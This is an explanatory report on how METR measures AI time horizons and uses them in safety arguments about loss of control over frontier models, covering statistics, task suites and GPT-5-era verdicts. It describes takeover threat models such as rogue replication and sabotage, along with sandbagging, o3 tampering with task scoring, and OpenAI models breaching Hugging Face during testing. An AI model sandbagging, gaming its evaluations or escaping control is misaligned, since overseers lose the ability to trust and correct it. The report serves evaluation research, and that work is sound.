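# Time horizons as safety evidence in outside evaluations of frontier AI models

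## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Several AI companies let outside organisations test their most capable models before release. The testers measure, among other things, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. In 2025 the nonprofit METR began to use time horizons as evidence about safety. METR argued that a model with a time horizon of only a few hours cannot automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control, and that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over it is therefore low.

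METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The difficulty was clear by June 2026, when the horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how METR treated cheating that it considered none of them robust (METR, 2026). It based its judgement instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

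The argument concerns what a model can do, regardless of what it may be inclined to do. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend. It also left out misuse by people, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and persuasion. METR said in 2026 that it focused on capability because the risk of losing control of current models is limited more by what they can do than by their alignment, though it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve.

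### Agents and the outsiders who test them

An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many steps. It might run a command, read the result, edit a file and try again, whereas a chatbot would return a single answer. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and tracks its progress. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which calls this software a "harness", notes that a model may finish a long task in a scaffold that saves its state and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, so a low score is less reliable evidence of a weak model.

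In a third-party pre-deployment evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests a model that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers receive early checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model), some of the company's own results and, where the test calls for it, versions with fewer safeguards or a view of the model's written reasoning. The schedule can be tight. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

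OpenAI summarises the findings of outside evaluations in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and says they help inform its deployment decisions. The findings can also help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold in a company's own safety policy. In June 2026, for example, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR tells readers not to mistake its evaluations for formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on non-public information.

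METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. According to its *Updates* page, it took its present name in December 2023 as it became a separate nonprofit. METR says it studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations, and the *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its list of evaluations starts with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Most of the entries are partnerships with the developer, but METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement.

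METR has criticised the idea that testing a model before release is enough. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that crash tests suit cars because the main risk of a car falls on the buyer. An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. METR's argument therefore also covers the models that the company will build next, because a verdict on the finished model comes too late if harm can occur before release.

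### What a time horizon of two hours means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given level of reliability. For example, the METR task suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes writing a small program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from a few examples. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes. A model with a 50% time horizon of about an hour should succeed at roughly half of the tasks of that length, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The hour is how long a human expert needs, and the model may take far less time, or more.

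METR obtains the figure by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on a fixed set of tasks. Nearly all the tasks are software work, from picking out a script by its file name (three seconds) to speeding up a financial testing tool thirtyfold (eight hours). David Rein, a METR researcher, gave three reasons for this focus in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The dangers that most concern METR depend heavily on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers also put much of their effort into these areas, and a computer can check the answers.

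The horizon describes a model's ability at a particular kind of work, not its general intelligence. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### The two threat models

A threat model is a stated route by which a model could cause serious harm. The METR report of November 2025 considers two.

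AI research and development (R&D) automation means AI systems that make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI assistance, or that otherwise set off a rapid "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves AI. METR worries that such a system could cause or amplify many other risks if someone stole it or handled it carelessly. One risk Rein described is that one organisation could get far ahead of all others and gain a dangerous amount of power. Another is that progress could be too fast for the methods used to check the systems, so that a model might learn how its evaluators work and game their tests before anyone noticed. Rein was unsure that the acceleration would happen at all, because AI progress also needs computing power and data, and a lack of these might hold up even a huge supply of automated researchers.

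An AI system capable of rogue replication can acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, keep them, and evade attempts to shut it down. It would have to buy or steal computing power while fraud investigators and the police tried to find it.

METR is ultimately concerned about an AI takeover, in which AI systems defeat or disempower humanity. It notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely a takeover is in the foreseeable future, but considers the risk serious enough to examine. Because the abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off in 2025, METR looked for abilities that would come earlier and would make a takeover much more plausible. It treated the two threat models as precursors of this kind, and concluded that if AI systems can do neither, the risk of takeover is probably low overall.

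That inference depends on the list of precursors, which METR concedes may be incomplete. An AI that could neither replicate itself nor speed up research tenfold might still sabotage work inside an AI company, for instance by weakening the safety measures meant for its successors. METR looked at sabotage in its GPT-5 evaluation. In November it dropped the general question after finding it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. It said that a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

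### Safety cases and inability arguments

The reasoning follows a model from older industries, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a survey of the field.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that the chance of its AI systems causing a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. It illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Goemans, Buhl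 and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, built a detailed template for the inability argument, using cyberattacks as the example. They define inability strictly, to mean that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without any safeguards. They chose this kind of argument as the simplest and best understood, and observed that developers already relied on it, often without saying so.

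An inability argument relies on substitute tests because no one can test the catastrophe itself. In the version that Clymer and colleagues describe, a team of experts lists the strategies by which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause the harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. Next, the developer has to show that the system fails even after training aimed at those tasks, and that this training would have brought out the ability if the system had it. The system must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, the experts must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and machines they are trying to anticipate, which Clymer and colleagues think could be hard to justify.

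METR's argument follows this pattern but measures capability differently. Goemans and colleagues derive separate proxy tasks from each danger, so a claim about finding software vulnerabilities is based on a test of that ability. METR runs one broad suite of tasks, condenses the results into a single number of hours, and compares that number with what each threat model would require. A continuous scale can show how far a model is from being dangerous as well as whether it already is, and Clymer and colleagues recommend using one where possible. However, somebody must decide how many hours count as dangerous.

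Clymer and colleagues expected developers to write safety cases and evaluators to judge them. In the time-horizon argument, however, the outside evaluator assembles most of the case, and the developer provides model access and assurances.

Nobody in this literature expected developers to be able to rely on inability arguments for long. Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from tests of dangerous capabilities as strong in practicality and in the confidence they can give, but weak in how far they extend to more powerful systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws the same conclusion and adds that developers will need alternatives just when the stakes have risen, but those alternatives still lack well-established methods.

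### The argument as a chain

Put in order, METR's reasoning has five links.

1. The model's measured time horizon is low.
2. The test did not understate the model's ability by enough to matter.
3. Models that the developer builds in the coming months will stay below a stated level.
4. That level is too low for AI R&D automation and too low for rogue replication.
5. The risk of a catastrophic loss of control over these models is therefore low.

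Only the time horizon is a measurement in the ordinary sense. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

The claim that the test did not understate the model's abilities rests partly on measurement and partly on trust. METR could recalculate the horizon with cheating counted as success and could try the model in other scaffolds. It had no good way to rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model), and it called its own evidence on that point weak. It also relied in part on statements by OpenAI that it did not independently verify.

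To cover future models, METR extrapolated past growth aggressively and reached a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then adopted 20 hours as a rounder and more cautious ceiling. This ceiling assumes that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend, though METR said it could not exclude one. An error in an earlier step would also change the worst case. If the tests had captured only half of the true horizon throughout, the same calculation would have given nearly 27 hours.

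METR's inference from 20 hours to "too low" is a judgement based on experience with earlier agents, which could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. No experiment has established the time horizon at which either threat model becomes feasible. Rein said METR would become much more concerned at roughly 40 hours, a working week, but said of the exact relation between hours and danger that "we don't really know".

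The conclusion is also a judgement, because it assumes that the two precursors cover most of the ways a takeover could begin. On that basis, METR described the takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over the following six months as "very low", provided the trend held.

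## How a time horizon is measured and how far the number can move

METR's reported time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depends on choices at every stage of the measurement. Some reasonable alternatives shift a recent model's horizon by a third, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double it. The growth rate of horizons from one model to the next is much steadier.

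### Choosing the tasks

The suite that METR used in 2025, described by Kwa and colleagues, has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person anywhere from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each. The third collection has 66 tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these short tasks so that it could place early models such as GPT-2, which could do nothing longer, on the same scale.

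A task qualifies only if a program can score the answer and a person can finish it from the instructions provided. METR had people complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Many benchmarks keep only the problems that current models fail, which makes the models look weaker relative to people than they are. METR chose most of its tasks for realism instead, and task writers drafted the very short ones before seeing any model attempt them.

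Some tasks are very similar. The tasks in one HCAST family are to make crosswords of several sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make most of the others. To stop large families from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. In March 2026 METR reported that dropping these weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

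The choice of tasks matters far more. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing or a scoring program had errors. The new suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer, up from 14. When METR measured some older models again with this suite, their horizons changed even though the models were the same.

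| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to chance variation between runs, and less to its switch to different software for running the tests. METR thought the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for deciding which tasks to include. A horizon therefore depends on the task suite used to measure it. GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on the new suite and the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 162 minutes on the old one, but this does not show that GPT-5 is the stronger model.

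### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It pays them bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others, and records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

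A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. In RE-Bench, by contrast, everyone has eight hours to score as highly as possible, and a model succeeds if it matches the average human score.

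Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out when it averages human times. Kwa and colleagues defend this by saying that people often failed because of things that would not affect a model, such as boredom or lacking the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. But counting only successes skews the average towards fast workers. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the people succeeded, so these tasks may be harder than their human times suggest, in which case a model that solves them gets too little credit. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to these people, it gave a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours on each task.

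*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis from November 2026 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at roughly three and a half to four hours. This upward correction is awkward for a safety argument, because underestimating a model's abilities weakens the argument more than overestimating them does.

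For some tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no usable human time, either because nobody attempted the task or because nobody succeeded. The original suite had 21 such tasks. In the larger suite the share is 29%, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a study by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. The gap is largest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

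*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that removing every task with an estimated time left the growth in horizons almost unchanged. The contributor suggests that METR's estimates may be good, or that most of these tasks were so hard that no model ever solved them, in which case a wrong time would hardly matter. If the second explanation is right, errors in the estimates will matter more as models begin to solve those tasks. The contributor also worried that contractors had a financial reason to exaggerate or lie about their times.

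METR measured the errors in its human times by comparing different people's attempts at the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are probably, on the whole, shorter than listed, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to end up in that group. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

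To estimate how much noise in the human times affects time horizons, METR added more noise, recorded how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to the case of no noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warned against relying on the exact figure and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the best models. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

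Some known flaws in the human times make horizons too long and others make them too short, and nobody has yet combined the corrections into a single figure. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another on the same task, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon could then be anywhere from 70 minutes to a little over six hours.

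A time horizon also depends on whose working time METR counts. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories to its maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict, but fell short of what the maintainers' times would. An hour on METR's scale is therefore closer to an hour of work by a newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

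### Running the agent

Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts every task in the suite six times under METR's current procedure, which makes over a thousand runs per model. The original study used about eight runs per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If the scoring program gives a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at the level a human had to reach. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.

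A model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, so METR learns less from repeated attempts than one might expect. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore largely reflects which tasks the model can do, and only partly luck on a given task.

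Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw with the success probability predicted by the fitted curve. Doubling the number of runs on the same tasks would therefore add little information, so the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

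### From successes and failures to a number of hours

METR summarises a model's results with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for outcomes that are either success or failure:

logit p(t) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time of a task in minutes and p(t) is the model's chance of completing it. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The slope β is how much the logit falls each time the task doubles in length, so a model with a large β goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer. For a given β, a more capable model has a higher α. METR fits each model separately, choosing the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

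Using a logarithmic scale for task length makes the substantial assumption that the step from 10 to 20 minutes is equal to the step from 10 to 20 hours.

At the 50% horizon the logit is zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β. At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, and METR reported an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The first is 5.4 times the second, or 2.43 doublings. Dividing 1.39, the log-odds of an 80% success rate, by 2.43 gives a β of about 0.57, which makes α about 4.2. Each doubling of a task's length therefore reduces the model's odds of success by about 43%.

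These two values give the model's chance of success on a task of any length, such as about 69% for a one-hour task and 29% for an eight-hour task. A 20-hour task, the ceiling that METR adopted for future models, is 2.89 doublings above the 50% horizon. The logit there is −1.65, or a chance of about 16%. A model with a 50% horizon of under three hours may therefore still complete some tasks several times as long. Since a model's runs on the same task mostly have the same outcome, 16% could mean that it completes about one in six 20-hour tasks fairly dependably and almost never completes the others.

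The accuracy of these chances depends on the estimate of the slope, β. The confidence interval for the 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes. If its true value were 60 minutes and the 50% horizon stayed the same, β would be 0.97 and the chance on a 20-hour task would drop to about 6%. The suite also has so few tasks of that length that this figure depends more on the formula than on observed successes or failures.

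The curve can in principle give a horizon for any level of reliability. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report horizons at such high reliability because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The method is therefore of little use for measuring near-perfect reliability.

### The confidence interval and the few tasks behind it

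METR calculated its interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a hierarchical bootstrap, a resampling method. A computer draws task families at random from the suite until it has as many as the suite contains, so some families are drawn more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from within those families, and attempts from within those tasks, in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

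Resampling the tasks shows that the horizon might have differed by a factor of about two in either direction if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind. The resulting interval does not account for error in the human times or in the shape of the curve. When ErnestScribbler added the random uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks partly cancel. An error that affects all the tasks in the same direction does not cancel, and resampling cannot reveal it.

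The larger suite looks somewhat more precise than it is. METR reported that it lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But most of the long tasks that produced the improvement have estimated human times, and the interval does not include the uncertainty in those estimates.

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), Shashwat Goel argues that the number depends on very few tasks. The best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and Goel counted only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

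METR's later work gives the objection some support. METR called the mix of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results. It also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose descriptions and solutions are publicly available. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that the previous model had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is generally good at making programs run faster or score higher, which is what RE-Bench tasks require. METR took this as an example of how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon even when nobody games the test.

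One reader's reply to *How to game the METR plot* concedes that the current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but points to the six years of growth that preceded them and to similar trends in other datasets. Goel had anticipated part of this defence, arguing in the original post that the method produces a steady exponential trend almost by definition, because once one assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves a single additional task will very probably continue the trend.

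Nguyen and Fithian note that the models' release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the growth over time is something METR observed rather than a product of the formula. If new models had solved no additional long tasks for a year, their horizons would have stayed flat under the same formula. Horizons rise by a steady multiple because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and new models have moved up that scale at a fairly constant pace. Goel's count of 14 tasks is good evidence against trusting any single model's horizon to within an hour or so, but much weaker evidence against the trend.

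### Other curves through the same results

Until March 2026, a penalty term in METR's fitting program mistakenly made every curve slightly too flat. METR found that removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max date from before this correction.

Even without the mistake, the logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly. For a strong model, it predicts almost certain success on anything that takes a person a few minutes, yet strong models sometimes fail such tasks. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitting program flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve drops below 80% success at a shorter task length and, for a strong model, below 50% at a longer one.

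To show how oddly the time horizon can behave, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, however easy the task, another gives all models the same slope, and several follow the data more closely instead of assuming a formula. For recent models, these alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The largest shifts are for Opus 4.6, whose ability is closest to the upper end of the task suite. Most of the results stay within the published confidence intervals. The version with one slope for all models best predicted results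 on task families that METR had left out of the fit.

The corrections to the two horizons have opposite signs, and for a safety argument the 80% horizon needs more care. If the published 50% horizons are too high, METR has been somewhat too cautious, but if the 80% horizons are too low, models are more dependable on moderately long tasks than METR assumed. METR's November 2025 report relied on the 80% horizon. It assumed that a model with a 50% horizon of about 20 hours would have an 80% horizon around a quarter as long, or five hours, and would therefore still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. If the 80% horizon were twice as long, it would be ten hours, which is more than a working day, and METR could no longer claim that failure rate. The correction for such a model may be smaller than it was for Opus 4.6.

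Another weakness of the 80% horizon is that it is not a separate measurement. It comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable values. In January 2026 METR pointed out that if a model improves on the long tasks at which it succeeds 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall, because better results on those tasks flatten the curve. METR would have preferred a more flexible curve but had not used one, partly because it wanted a method that readers could easily understand, and partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought, a check on whether the trend depended on the choice of 50%. It serves that purpose well. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

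Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) says METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Moss used item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Moss still wrote that METR's two-stage method "gets the main story right". METR's own alternatives a month later moved the 80% horizons by a factor of two at most. Given either result, an evaluator can't treat a published 80% horizon as a precise statement about reliability.

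Nguyen and Fithian used the same family of methods to test the assumption behind the logarithm, that equal multiples of human time mean equal steps in difficulty. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared these difficulties with the human times. The overall relationship is strong and close to a straight line, but the line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

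Part of the explanation may be that the time people take on short tasks includes overhead that has little to do with the difficulty of the work. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with the flat stretch built in predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's curves on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so this criticism largely doesn't affect the 50% horizons in METR's safety reports. It matters more for an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which is at the edge of the flat stretch, where a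 small change in a model's success rate greatly shifts the point at which the curve crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty should continue beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. Difficulty might rise more steeply for longer tasks, or it might level off again, in which case horizons would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. METR could find out only by building longer tasks and timing people on them.

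### Why comparisons are firmer than hours

If every human time in the suite were half its true value, every model's horizon would be halved too, but the ratios between horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. This is why the possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons has so little effect on the trend. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, doubling times changed by less than 10%.

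The choice of tasks also tends to move every model's horizon in the same direction, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the results of different models. A suite with unusually easy tasks for its human times raises all their horizons, and they concluded that the slope of the trend deserves more confidence than any particular model's horizon. In November 2025, for example, METR removed seven tasks that it considered flawed, which raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or by about 28%. GPT-5's horizon rose by just as much.

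The cancellation works best between models of similar ability. When METR changed from 170 to 228 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The comparison was much less stable across a wider gap in ability, with GPT-5's horizon going from 16 times that of GPT-4 (version 1106) to 59 times. Models that far apart succeed and fail on different parts of the suite, so adding or revising tasks in one part can change one model's horizon without changing the other's. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 also shortened, from 165 days to 131.

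Errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task do not cancel either. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated the human times. The annotators underestimated the times for the easiest problems in particular. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, exaggerated later progress, and probably helps explain why the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias of this sort in METR's suite but could not test for it with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled contractors, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the best models' horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

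METR's safety argument uses both comparisons between models and the absolute value of the time horizon. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an ordinary step up from GPT-5 by comparing the two similar models on the same tasks. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, but most of the uncertainty is common to both, so METR could still conclude that the newer model had made no surprising leap. The claim that the newer model's horizon is low depends on the absolute value, so it is subject to all the uncertainty in the human times.

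The projection to future models multiplies the measured horizon by a growth factor. Over several years, the growth rate matters more than the starting horizon. Starting from a 39-minute horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving it would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Over METR's six months, the starting horizon matters more. A horizon grows 2.8-fold in that time if it doubles every four months and 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven. Those results differ by a factor of about 1.6, less than the factor of 2.3 by which the starting horizon could be wrong. If the starting horizon were too low by that factor, correcting it would push METR's worst case well past the 20-hour ceiling.

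Evaluators can infer the danger level from how earlier agents with known horizons behaved in practice. An error shared by all the human times then shifts the danger level and the new model's horizon together, so the comparison still holds. If evaluators instead set the danger level in hours of real work, as Rein did with the 40-hour week, the horizon has to be right in absolute terms.

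## What evaluators concluded about GPT-5 and the Claude models

In February 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but drew no firm conclusion about the model's safety. By November, it was assessing the safety of models that OpenAI had not yet built. The table lists five OpenAI models that METR tested before their release during this period.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval in OpenAI's system card | METR's testing period | METR's safety conclusion |
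|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February) | about 30 min | none | 7 days | No verdict; such tests allow only "limited safety assurances" |
| o3 (April) | about 1 h 30 min | none | 15 days | Results do not indicate significant catastrophic risk |
| o4-mini (April) | about 1 h 15 min | none | 15 days | No separate verdict |
| GPT-5 (August) | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 5 min to 4 h 30 min | 3 weeks | Both threat models unlikely "with some margin", and probably still unlikely after further incremental development |
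| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2 weeks | Both threat models unlikely for six more months if the trend holds; takeover risk "very low" |

METR also published time horizons for Anthropic's Claude models. However, Anthropic itself made the safety argument for Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, and based it mainly on other evidence.

### GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini

METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. According to the system card by OpenAI (2025), METR ran quick experiments with a scaffold designed for o1. The card reported the resulting time horizon of about 30 minutes before METR had published a description of its method. METR's results were in line with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

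On safety, METR warned only that testing a model after training has finished lets an outside party give limited assurances at best. It said stronger assurances might require tests during development, tests for sandbagging, and an allowance for abilities the testers had failed to draw out. Only OpenAI ruled on autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 low risk in that category.

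In April METR went further with o3. OpenAI reported that METR did not consider its results to indicate that o3 "poses significant catastrophic risks". This conclusion covers only one model and what one set of tests showed about it, and METR repeated its warning about limited assurances alongside it. METR also encountered a new difficulty in the tests, because o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a program running on a graphics processor, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

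o3 and o4-mini had longer time horizons than any other public model, and longer than METR had projected from earlier trends. This underestimate barely weakened a verdict on o3 itself, which rested on what METR had just measured, but it would have mattered much more to a verdict on o3's successors. METR did not issue a conclusion about a model's successors until four months later, and that conclusion relied on new models staying close to the trend.

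### GPT-5

METR tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 over three weeks and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which OpenAI rounded to 2 hours 15 minutes. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 26 minutes. The 50% figure was about one and a half times o3's and consistent with the long-term trend.

In its system card for the model, OpenAI listed four conclusions that METR had reached "tentatively":

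1. GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
2. It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its own capabilities, or to sabotage further AI development.
3. It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.
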